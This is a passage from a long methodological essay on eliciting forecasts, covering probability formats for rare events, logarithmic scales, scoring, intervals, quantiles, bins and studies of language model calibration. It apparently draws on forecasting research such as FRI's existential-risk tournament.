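Readers disagreed about the cause in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). One thought that people who see percentages stay between 1 and 99. Another suspected that the examples of rare events mattered more than the switch to "1 in X". A reply argued that the format would matter even with few examples, because people mostly see "1 in a million" used for things like lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. A chance of 0.1% also sounds low, while the equal chance of 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Someone who only wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" could therefore give very different numbers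 in the two formats.

One reader proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other would see common events as "1 in X" chances, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on 5 and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause.

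In a related test, FRI removed the rarest examples from the list and asked the public again. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. The examples therefore explain at least part of the drop. These respondents seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything on the list", so their number depended on which examples the list included. Karger did not say how far the median moved, so the size of this effect is unknown.

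It matters more whether the tournament's own figures would drop in the same way, because people cite them in debates about AI risk. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity in the same discussion, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public. A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller, but replied that it could be much smaller than a drop of six orders of magnitude and still be large. The critic argued that even if the format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the risk estimates would still change massively.

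Those invented drops would change the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% to about 1 in 330,000, almost eliminating the eightfold disagreement between the groups.

The employee's expectation is plausible. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding the extreme answers made superforecasters' forecasts much less accurate, so their small probabilities contain information. But that finding concerns answers below 14%, and is weak evidence of whether superforecasters can tell 0.1% from 0.001%. At the time of the interview, FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, the medians of 1% and 6% are best read as answers to a percentage question. The size of the format effect is unknown and could be several orders of magnitude.

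### Logarithmic scales

The simplest logarithmic scale for probabilities is a menu of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. A magnifier scale keeps the familiar line from 0 to 100% and enlarges the part below 1%.

*The Improbability Scale* replaces the probability p with −log₁₀(p), which counts the factors of ten below certainty, so a 1 in 1,000 chance becomes 3. The value is 0.8 for rolling a seven with two dice, 5.4 for being struck by lightning within a given year, and 8.1 for winning the Powerball jackpot. Most risks that people talk about fit between 0 and 10, and no value stands for "impossible". The disadvantage is that high probabilities are squeezed together near zero, with 90% at 0.046 and 99% at 0.004. Log-odds are symmetric, with 1% at −4.6 and 99% at +4.6.

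People can give log-odds without knowing it. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019), crowd workers judged how likely one sentence was, given another, by moving a slider. The program converted the slider's position x, from 0 to 10,000, into the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − 5000))),

where β sets how steep the curve is. Equal movements of the slider then change the log-odds by equal amounts. If β is 0.001, for example, the leftmost tenth of the slider covers 0.7% to 1.8% and the middle tenth covers 38% to 62%. The aim was to record differences of less than one percentage point. In pilot tests, however, people chose much lower probabilities for some events that were only slightly less likely, such as those just below 50%, and the researchers used these tests to tune β. A slider that is too steep can thus turn a mild doubt into a tiny probability.

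Logarithmic scales also have a visible range, which may influence people just as the range from 0 to 100 does. On a menu from 100% down to 1 in 10 million, the middle is about 1 in 3,000. If the menu stops at 1 in 1,000, the middle is about 1 in 30. Someone who has no idea and picks the middle would give answers a hundred times apart on the two menus, and someone who picks the lowest value would give answers 10,000 times apart. A small slip also matters more, because choosing the neighbouring option changes the answer tenfold.

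### Comparing with reference events

Reference events give forecasters something to compare an unfamiliar risk with. Karger demonstrated this during the interview by asking Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that allergic reactions probably kill more people than lightning now and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer was around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison cut her error from at least twentyfold to less than 1.5-fold. It also raised her estimate, whereas the survey's examples had lowered the public's. Karger said he didn't know whether this works on average.

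The comparison helped because Rodriguez knew something about both stings and lightning. If someone can't say whether AI is more likely to end humanity than a newborn is to become president, that comparison only gives them a number to copy.

The time span can also cause confusion. The survey's lightning figure is for a whole lifetime, and the chance for one year would be roughly 80 times smaller, so a forecaster who compares a yearly risk with the lifetime figure starts out wrong by about that factor. The examples should therefore cover the same period as the question and extend well above and below any plausible answer. Giving different lists to different forecasters is an easy way to check whether the lists influence their answers.

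### Breaking the event into steps

A forecaster can also avoid stating a tiny probability directly by estimating the probability of each step that leads to the event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended conditional trees, diagrams in which each branch has a probability that assumes the earlier branches have happened. If an event needs four steps, each with a 10% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Each estimate is large enough for ordinary percentages to work, and people who disagree can find the step they disagree about.

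When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, the errors multiply too. If four steps each have a 10% probability, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000. Estimating each step at 15% instead gives about 1 in 2,000, which is five times too high.

Treating the steps as independent can cause larger errors in the other direction. Suppose a disaster requires a pandemic to start, escape containment and defeat every vaccine, and each step seems 10% likely by itself. Multiplying gives 1 in 1,000. But a pathogen that has escaped containment is probably unusually dangerous, so the chances of the later steps might be 30% and 50%. The probability is then 1.5%, fifteen times higher. Adding more steps makes this mistake worse, and a tree leaves out any route to the disaster that its author did not think of.

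Splitting an event into alternative causes tends to raise estimates of its probability. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned about people who give a whole set of outcomes a lower probability than the sum of its parts. For example, a forecaster might put extinction at 0.5%, then give 0.3% each to AI, pandemics and nuclear war, which add up to 0.9%. Comparing the two figures exposes the contradiction but doesn't show which one to change.

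*Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk assessment gives a hazard's probability on the assumption that its main argument is correct. Suppose an analysis puts the probability at 1 in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the hazard's probability is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. The same doubt would hardly change a calculated probability of 20%. The paper recommends estimating the same risk with independent models and having a team of devil's advocates challenge the team that made the assessment.

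Engineers use a similar method, the fault tree, which traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews fault trees alongside expert elicitation, opinion polls and simplified models, and concludes that each has benefits and limitations.

### Language models

All the evidence so far comes from studies of people. No published test seems to have compared percentages with odds, log-odds or powers of ten for language models forecasting rare events whose outcomes are now known.

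The closest evidence concerns linear scales. Dai and Wang found that models mostly choose multiples of five, which are too coarse for a question whose answer is 0.02%. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes tests that put an irrelevant high or low number into a problem. When GPT-4o-mini gave several estimates on a scale up to 100, its answers were 3.3 percentage points higher after the high number than after the low one. On a scale up to 13, the difference was 0.9 points. The tests had only four cases per condition, too few to prefer one scale to the other. But if irrelevant numbers can shift a model's answer by even one percentage point, the shift would be larger than any probability below 1%.

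Models may also give values that a coarse scale does not allow. In the same experiments, the small model Qwen3-8B began to use half-steps on a scale up to 15 when it had to give several estimates. Its average error was 18.5 points when it gave a single answer and 5.1 when it gave several, again with only four cases.

Language models make the survey's confusion easier to avoid. A program can ask a model the same question with and without examples, as a percentage and as "1 in X". If each version is asked in a separate session, the model will not remember its earlier answers. Converting the answers to log-odds shows how far the format moved them. A large gap means the model has no stable estimate, whichever format is better. The program should also ask for each small probability in two notations, because confusing 0.1% with 0.1 changes the answer a hundredfold.

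### How many questions it takes to tell 1% from 0.1%

Finding out which format is more accurate requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, which is difficult for rare events because few of them happen. Suppose one forecaster says 1% on every question and another says 0.1%. Under the log score, the 0.1% forecaster scores 0.009 higher on each question where the event doesn't happen and 2.30 lower on each question where it does. One event therefore offsets the 0.1% forecaster's advantage from about 254 questions without an event. The table shows how often the less accurate forecaster gets the better score, assuming that the questions are independent.

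| Resolved questions | True chance is 1%, but the 0.1% forecaster wins | True chance is 0.1%, but the 1% forecaster wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 300 | 20% | 4% |
| 500 | 4% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% |

Telling a probability of 1% from one of 0.1% takes around 500 questions if the chance of mistaking either for the other is to stay below 10%. The number of questions needed grows in proportion as the probabilities shrink, to about 5,000 for telling 0.1% from 0.01% and about 500,000 for telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million. Questions that share a cause provide less information, since a hundred questions about one possible war may all resolve the same way.

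Forecasting tournaments are far smaller. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Even if all 38 questions had concerned events with a true chance of 1%, the chance that none of them happened would have been 68%. The check also compared groups of forecasters rather than answer formats.

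Earthquake forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of human extinction, because they can be divided into many small bins, in each of which an earthquake either happens or doesn't. An extinction forecast can't be divided this way, and nobody would survive to score it if extinction happened. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) calculated how often a score would favor one forecast over another when the forecasts had 2,000 to 20,000 bins. The chance of this rose with the number of bins, and the Brier and log scores mostly behaved alike.

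### Checks that do not wait for rare events

Karger suggested testing formats on risks whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Researchers can score each answer against the true frequency and measure the error in factors of ten. Rodriguez's first guess about stings was at least 1.3 factors of ten too low, and her second was 0.15 too low. A few dozen such questions could be enough to detect a difference between formats that would take thousands of ordinary questions to detect.

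When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, FRI was running a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold. FRI does not appear to have published a full comparison since.

Tests on known frequencies have two weaknesses. Language models may have memorised the figures, so testing them fairly requires obscure or newly published ones. Skill with known frequencies also might not transfer to events that have never happened. Karger proposed approaching such events gradually, for example by asking for the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the risk.

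Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a separate group of skilled forecasters. FRI's researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-term questions. The group paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as the group paid for accuracy, and both did better than the group that received neither incentive. On extinction questions, reciprocal scoring can encourage careful thought, but it can't reveal a bias caused by the format, because if a percentage scale pushes everyone towards 1%, the people who predict 1% will get the best scores.

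### Choosing a format for possible rare events

When the chance might be below about 5%, a reasonable procedure for both people and models is to ask first for the order of magnitude (1% to 10%, 0.1% to 1%, and so on), with an open category at the bottom. The next step is to ask for a number within the chosen band, written both as a percentage with decimals and as "1 in X". The open category lets people answer "lower than all of these" instead of copying the smallest number offered. This advice is based on arithmetic and on the survey's failure, not on tests showing that it improves accuracy.

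If a decision depends on the answer, it is worth asking a second group of forecasters in a different format. If the two medians differ by a factor of a thousand, it is better to report a range that includes both than to average them, because an average would hide how little the forecasters know.

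## Asking for a number: single values, intervals, quantiles or bins

When the answer to a question is a number, such as next year's inflation, a forecaster can give a single value, an interval, quantiles or bins.

### A single value

The question "What will the price be?" does not specify which number the forecaster should give. Suppose someone sees a 45% chance that gasoline will cost $3.80, a 30% chance of $4.00 and a 25% chance of $6.00 after a refinery shutdown. The most likely value is $3.80, the median is $4.00 and the mean is $4.41.

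The best of these answers depends on the score. Under absolute error it is the median, with an expected error of 59 cents, compared with 61 cents for $3.80 and 80 cents for $4.41. Under squared error it is the mean, and when only exact hits count it is the most likely value. Someone who buys fuel for a fleet of trucks needs the mean, because the mean times the number of gallons is the expected bill. The question should therefore specify which value to forecast, and the score should match it.

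People also build safety margins into single values. Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, describe someone who expects a project to take 10 days. If finishing late is worse than finishing early, that person would name a higher figure, such as 12 days. A reader who sees only the 12 can't separate the forecast from the margin.

Asking a model for a single value many times is a poor way to recover its uncertainty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B named only two different airports when asked 300 times for one destination for a flight from Indianapolis. When asked once for a full distribution, it named 35. These were destinations, not numerical forecasts, but a model that answers $3.90 almost every time would look certain for the same reason.

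Another approach is to attach a confidence score to the single value. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, turned each score C, between 0 and 1, into the standard deviation of a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

σ = σ_max(1 − C) + σ_min C.

The researcher has to choose σ_max and σ_min, and those choices largely determine the result. One of the paper's questions is how many spacecraft will land on the moon in 2025, and the answer given is 3 with a confidence of 0.65. If σ_min is 1 and σ_max is 10, the standard deviation is 4.15, and the curve puts almost a quarter of its probability on a negative number of landings. If σ_max is 100 instead, the standard deviation is 35.65. It is better to ask the forecaster for the spread.

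### An interval and its score

Coverage alone can't measure the quality of intervals. A forecaster who answers "between zero and a trillion" to nine questions out of ten and names a single wrong value for the tenth has perfect coverage for a 90% interval and has revealed nothing. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

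S = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l,

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and just u − l if y is inside. Here α is the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.10 for a 90% interval, so each unit of a miss costs 20 times as much as a unit of width. Lower is better.

The forecaster in the gasoline example gave $3.40 to $4.60, and the price was $4.103, so the score is 1.20. An interval of $3.70 to $4.05 would have missed by 5.3 cents and scored 0.35 + 20 × 0.053 = 1.41. An interval of $3.70 to $4.10 would have missed by only 0.3 cents and scored 0.46. This last interval counts as a miss when measuring coverage, but it has the best score of the three.

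The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. For a 90% interval, a forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the p5 and the p95, which leaves a 5% chance on each side. The question should include this explanation, because few people would work it out from the formula.

People's intervals are usually too narrow. In experiments with general-knowledge questions, ranges that people call 90% certain often contain the answer only about half the time. How narrow the ranges are depends on how the experimenter asks. People tend to give wider ranges when they name the low and high ends in separate steps than when they give the whole range at once, probably because each step makes them look for different evidence. They are also less overconfident when they judge the chance that a ready-made range contains the answer. Bins are ready-made ranges,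 but they have another problem, which the inflation surveys below show.

### How often models' intervals contain the answer

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 language models on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. A program generated the questions from news articles, and they resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 articles published from January to August 2025. For each question, they then gave a median and the lower and upper ends of a 90% interval.

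No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts these figures by about 1.3 points, so the shortfall is too large to be chance, but the order of the top three is less certain.

Some of the questions are odd. One asks how much yearly climate finance rich countries have promised by 2035, a figure agreed in November 2024, and another asks for the death toll of an air crash in June 2025. A model that forecasts well can still miss such a number by misreading the question. The program may also have recorded some wrong answers. If 3% were wrong, a perfectly calibrated model would still reach about 87%, so such errors could explain only a small part of the gap.

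Coverage fell as the true answer grew. Most models exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but when it was over 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Coverage also fell with the number of search rounds, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think models search longer when a question is harder. If so, a program could widen the interval after a long search.

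A request for an interval has to state the confidence level. When GPT-5.1 was asked only for Montreal's population in 2027, it added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, but nobody can check the coverage of a range that has no stated probability. Leaving the 90% level out of the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Three models widened their intervals as the target rose from 80% to 90% and 95%, but by too little, so the gap between target and coverage grew.

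Earlier and smaller models hardly responded to the requested confidence level. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used order-of-magnitude questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Intervals with a stated confidence of 99% contained the answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of the answers when it was asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

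Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that this plateau occurs because the model uses only a slice of its own probability distribution on each attempt. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a 99.8% interval can't cover much more than 65%. To test whether GPT-4o-mini had more uncertainty than its written intervals showed, they also built intervals from the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% for a 90% target and from 64% to 90% for a 99% target. However, the interval score became worse at 90%, and most companies don't provide enough of these probabilities to use the method.

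The lowest coverage comes from a test on population statistics. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Depending on the model and its reasoning effort, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

The wording probably made this worse. The example prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which in statistics usually reflects the sampling error of a survey. With thousands of respondents, that error is only a point or two either side, however little the model knows about Germans. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had instead told models to express their uncertainty about the true average. The results on 178 statistics from similar data were more varied, with models overconfident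 about health and company finance but underconfident about salaries. In the finance data, the best models needed three standard deviations on each side to capture 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal curve would need 1.3.

More reasoning does not reliably improve coverage. In Hobor and colleagues' test, coverage did not change significantly with effort. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, high effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Model choice mattered more. In Hobor and colleagues' test, coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

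### What quantiles add

When an interval misses the true value, that miss doesn't show whether the forecaster's estimates are always too low, always too high or given with intervals that are too narrow. If the forecaster gives several quantiles, a program can check each one separately.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models for five quantiles, from p10 to p90, and measured how often outcomes fell below them. Some questions were about quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as a nation's treasury, and others were about past measles outbreaks in US states. For the most distant game forecasts, only 61% of outcomes fell below the p90, instead of 90%. For measles counts 16 weeks ahead, 21% fell below the p90 and 10% below the p50. Interval coverage alone would not have shown that most measles forecasts were far too low.

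More capable models can look better or worse on the same answers, depending on the score. Merrill and colleagues took the game forecasts and used each model's quantiles to calculate its probability that the outcome would exceed a typical value. More capable models tended to do better on the Brier score for that yes/no question (a rank correlation of 0.50 between general capability and accuracy) but worse on CRPS (−0.51).

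More capable models set higher upper quantiles for quantities that had been growing fast. When the growth stopped, a few enormous overshoots outweighed many good forecasts in the CRPS, which counts how far off a forecast is, while the Brier score for one threshold can never exceed 1. For example, if 500 people fall ill and a forecaster's 90th percentile was a million, the pinball loss on that one quantile is 0.1 × 999,500, or almost 100,000. The finding concerns series whose fast growth stopped, but it means that success on yes/no questions doesn't guarantee good numerical forecasts.

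### Quantiles or bins for people

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, reports the main experiment on people, with 1,147 participants recruited online. Over five surveys, they answered sets of six questions about quantities, such as the dollar's value in rubles on 31 May 2024. In the quantile format, they gave values for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the bin format, they divided 100% among five ranges, which for the ruble question ran from "less than 80" to "95 or more". Two of the sets appeared in both the first and the last survey, with the formats swapped.

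Quantiles gave a much more stable picture of who forecasts well.

| Measure | Quantiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy that the three middle surveys could predict (R²) | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Consistency across the six questions of a set (Cronbach's α, 1 is best) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |

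Zhu and colleagues used simulated forecasters to find out why quantile scores reveal more about skill than bin scores. When an outcome is roughly what everyone expected, most forecasters put a lot of probability on the right bin, so good and mediocre forecasters get nearly the same score. When the outcome is a surprise, only poor forecasters who happened to put an extreme probability on the right bin get perfect scores. Quantile scores change gradually with the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so they contain more information about skill.

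The study scored the two formats with different rules and measured how consistently each format ranks people, so these results don't show that quantile forecasts are more accurate. Some of the consistency may also come from misunderstanding. Some participants gave quantiles in reverse order, with the highest value at 5%, or gave values that rose to the middle and then fell, like a bell curve. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, the full paper, reports in its abstract that errors were more frequent with quantiles than with bins. Someone who misreads the format every time gets bad scores every time, which raises the correlation without any difference in forecasting skill. This can't be the whole explanation, because quantiles still did better in the simulation, where nobody misreads the format.

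Eyting and Schmidt found a way to ask people for quantiles without mentioning probability. Participants make several point predictions, each with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. If underestimating a duration by a day is penalized 19 times as heavily as overestimating it by a day, the best prediction is the p95, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. In their laboratory experiment, this method was faster than filling in bins, participants found it less difficult, and their answers agreed better with a decision they made afterwards. It was also more accurate when participants had received different information, but neither method was better on every measure.

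### Where the question writer puts the bins

Bins influence people's answers because people treat them as a hint about what is normal. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) measured this effect in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*. In December 2021 they asked 1,301 Americans how likely different inflation rates were over the next 12 months. One group of about 100 saw the ten bins that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses in its household survey, and twelve other groups saw altered versions.

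| Bins | Range of the closed bins | Average forecast | Average uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved down 12 points | −24% to 0% | −0.32% | 3.78 |
| Moved down 4 points | −16% to 8% | 4.31% | 3.30 |
| Standard | −12% to 12% | 5.56% | 3.08 |
| Moved up 4 points | −8% to 16% | 6.59% | 3.38 |
| Moved up 12 points | 0% to 24% | 8.15% | 3.54 |
| Twice as wide | −24% to 24% | 6.23% | 6.08 |
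| Four times as wide | −48% to 48% | 10.98% | 8.85 |

Prices rose by 6.5% over the following year, so the bins moved up by four points produced the most accurate average. That was luck, since choosing the right bins in advance requires knowing roughly what the answer will be. Doubling the width of the bins also doubled the apparent uncertainty, so whether people seem overprecise depends on the bins the researcher chooses.

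Part of the effect comes from how the analyst calculates the average. The first and last bins are open ("this much or less" and "this much or more"), so the analyst has to assume a width for them. Becker and colleagues made each open bin twice as wide as its neighbour. In the version moved down by 12 points, everything above 0% falls into one open bin, which the analyst treats as 0% to 8%. The simplest calculation places all of a bin's probability at its midpoint, so a person who is sure of 7% inflation gets a recorded forecast of 4%. That is the highest average this calculation allows, but the actual average was −0.53%. People must therefore also have moved a lot of their probability below zero because of the bins.

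The effect also varies between people and topics. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* compared bins with questions about scenarios in a large survey of American households. The same people gave different inflation distributions in the two formats, and the size of the difference varied with their social and demographic characteristics. The difference was smaller but still noticeable for unemployment.

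All of these results come from people, but irrelevant numbers can also shift a model's probability estimates, so bins probably influence models too. Quantiles avoid this risk because the forecaster supplies the values. They are the better default for both people and models if someone checks the answers for misunderstandings.

Bins are still better for small counts and for outcomes with a gap in the middle. Suppose a company will sell about 10 aircraft if a deal fails and about 100 if it succeeds, and the forecaster gives the deal a 30% chance. The p50 is near 10 and the p75 near 100. Spreading the probability evenly between these quantiles would put 25% on the range from 10 to 100, although the forecaster thinks sales between those two values are very unlikely.

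### Asking a model for quantiles

Renda and colleagues compared three ways of asking o4-mini and GPT-4o for a distribution: the parameters of a curve, five quantiles, or a mean and a standard deviation. The choice made no consequential difference to accuracy or calibration. The models are old and the questions concerned existing statistics, but the result is a reason to use whichever format is most convenient. Quantiles are the easiest to check, because each is a plain statement in the units of the question.

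A good request states the quantity, the units, the date and the source that will settle the question, then asks for the p5, p25, p50, p75 and p95 with a short explanation of each level. It should also say that the spread must reflect the model's uncertainty about the outcome. Asking for p1 and p99 adds little with models like those in Epstein and colleagues' test, whose 99% intervals were hardly wider in effect than their 90% intervals.

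The program should then check four things:

- **Order.** The values must rise from p5 to p95. If they are exactly reversed, the model probably read the levels as chances of exceeding the value. Sorting them would repair that case, but it would also turn a bell-curve answer into a neat and meaningless distribution, so asking again is safer.
- **Units.** Renda and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B because it misread units so badly. Their prompts warn models to answer 3.5 and not 3,500,000 when the unit is millions of dollars. A median ten times higher or lower than the latest known figure deserves a second request.
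- **Limits.** A percentage of the population can't exceed 100, and a count can't be negative.
- **Missing answers.** Merrill and colleagues could read only 52% to 79% of the forecasts from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the data set.

Missing answers can make a model look better than it is. At low reasoning effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its allowance before answering 89% of Hobor and colleagues' questions, and its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At high effort it answered every question, with a median error of 24.2%. The questions it answered at low effort were evidently easy ones. A fair comparison between formats or models uses only the questions that all of them answered and reports how many each one failed to answer.

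### From quantiles to a full distribution

Five quantiles leave gaps that the program has to fill. The simplest way is to draw straight lines between the points on the cumulative curve, as Merrill and colleagues did. This is the even spread that gave the 40% chance of a price above $4.00, and it keeps every stated value. But the density, which the log score uses, jumps at each quantile. In the gasoline example it is 1.0 just below the p75 of $4.15 and 0.44 just above it, so an outcome of $4.14 gets a log score of 0 and one of $4.16 gets −0.81, although their CRPS is nearly the same.

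A smooth curve removes the jumps. It must not dip between the points, because a dip in a cumulative curve means a negative probability. Ordinary smoothing curves can dip, but the PCHIP method can't, and at least one successful maker of forecasting programs uses it on Metaculus.

The third option is to fit a standard curve with a mean and a spread. This gives a smooth distribution with tails, but the curve usually can't pass through all five points. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, first fitted respondents' answers with the metalog, a very flexible curve defined by its quantiles. When that failed, it tried other families in turn, ending with a shifted log-normal curve. The researchers also dropped respondents with fewer than three usable points.

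The choice of method matters most beyond the last quantile. The table applies different methods to the same five gasoline quantiles ($3.40, $3.70, $3.90, $4.15 and $4.60). The fitted curves match the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Method | Chance of a price above $4.00 | Chance of a price above $5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, range ends at $6.00 | 40% | 3.6% |
| Straight lines, range ends at $10.00 | 40% | 4.6% |
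| Normal curve | 50% | 0.3% |
| Log-normal curve (normal for the logarithm of the price) | 45% | 0.5% |

The forecast gives prices above $4.60 a total chance of 5% but doesn't specify how that chance is spread. Whether the risk of reaching $5.00 is 1 in 30 or 1 in 300 therefore depends on the program. If that risk matters, it is better to ask for it directly as a yes/no question and add the answer as another point on the curve. The straight-line method also gives more weight to high prices when the question writer chooses a higher limit, even if the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

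The ends of the range need care on platforms such as Metaculus, which takes a numerical forecast as a list of points, usually 201, on the cumulative curve. If an end is closed, the outcome can't lie beyond it, so the curve must reach 0% or 100% there. If it is open, the outcome can lie beyond it, and Metaculus requires the forecast to put at least 0.1% there. Suppose the range in the gasoline question had an open end at $4.50. By the straight-line method, the chance of a higher price is 5% plus two-ninths of 20%, or 9.4%. A program that moved the p95 down to $4.50 to fit the range would leave only 5% above it, almost halving that chance.

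### Correcting intervals that are too narrow

Models' intervals are usually too narrow, but a program can widen them based on the model's past errors, a method called conformal prediction. In Hobor and colleagues' version, the program takes each past question with a known answer and divides the error of the model's central estimate by the width of its interval. With 99 past questions and a 90% target, it picks the 90th smallest of these ratios. For each new question, it multiplies the width of the model's interval by that ratio, and the widened interval runs that distance on each side of the central estimate. If the ratio is 0.8, the gasoline interval of $3.40 to $4.60 around $3.90 becomes $2.94 to $4.86.

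This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and data set. Epstein and colleagues used a version that moves both ends outward by a fixed amount, which suits their test because every answer is a power of ten. On average, this version improved the interval score by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level.

The correction works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and it guarantees coverage only on average. The intervals from Qin and Andriushchenko's models contained the true value much more often when it was small than when it was large, so a single correction would make the intervals for small numbers too wide and leave those for large numbers too narrow. Separate corrections for different kinds of question solve this, but each needs enough data. Hobor and colleagues flagged any group with fewer than 15 past questions as insufficient. The correction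 also doesn't improve the central estimate.

Several winners of Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament thought that Metaculus's template for forecasting programs handled numerical questions poorly, and one said that asking for a mean and a standard deviation worked better than asking for percentiles. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, another maker of forecasting programs describes widening the normal curve on every numerical question, then stopping because this made calibration in the tails worse. These are anecdotes, and nobody has shown that the changes caused the results. But they fit the evidence that some intervals need far more widening than others, which is a reason to estimate the correction from resolved questions instead of guessing it.

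## Asking about quantities that can multiply: linear or logarithmic scales

Some quantities grow by factors instead of by steady amounts. An epidemic can double every week, prices in a currency crisis can rise a hundredfold in a year, and the computing power available for a task can grow tenfold in a few years. For such quantities, the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale affects how people answer, how a program interpolates between their answers, and which forecasts look accurate.

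### The same quantiles on two scales

Suppose a forecaster expects an outbreak to reach 100 cases at the p50 and 10,000 at the p90. The p70 is halfway between them in probability. Interpolating on a linear scale gives a p70 of 5,050 cases, while interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives 1,000, which is ten times 100 and a tenth of 10,000.

| | Straight-line | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| p70 | 5,050 | 1,000 |
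| Chance of more than 1,000 cases | 46% | 30% |
| Average number of cases between the p50 and the p90 | 5,050 | 2,150 |
| CRPS from thresholds between 100 and 10,000, if 100 cases occur | 1,023 | 389 |
| The same, if 10,000 cases occur | 4,983 | 6,670 |

The forecaster gave the same two numbers in both columns, so the program alone causes these differences. The logarithmic curve scores better if the outbreak stays small and worse if it grows large.

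The logarithmic curve is usually more plausible when the main uncertainty is the growth rate. If an outbreak has 100 cases now and doubles every 7 days, it will have 1,600 in four weeks. Doubling every 10 days would give about 700, and doubling every 5 days about 4,850. The fast scenario is about 3,250 cases above the middle one and the slow scenario about 900 below it, but the distances are closer when measured as factors (3.0 and 2.3).

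A logarithmic scale also gives more detail at the low end. If Metaculus's 201 points cover a linear range from 0 to 100,000, neighbouring points are 500 cases apart, so an outbreak of 50 and one of 400 fall into the same step. On a logarithmic range from 1 to 100,000, each point is about 6% above the last. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a common solution for counts that can be zero is to add 1 before taking logarithms.

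### What people drew on a logarithmic axis

McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, examined how people used a logarithmic axis. When mpox spread to new countries in May 2022, they posted six questions on Metaculus, and 442 people submitted 1,275 forecasts by the end of July. Five questions asked for numbers, such as total cases in Canada by 1 July. Some questions used a logarithmic axis and others a linear one.
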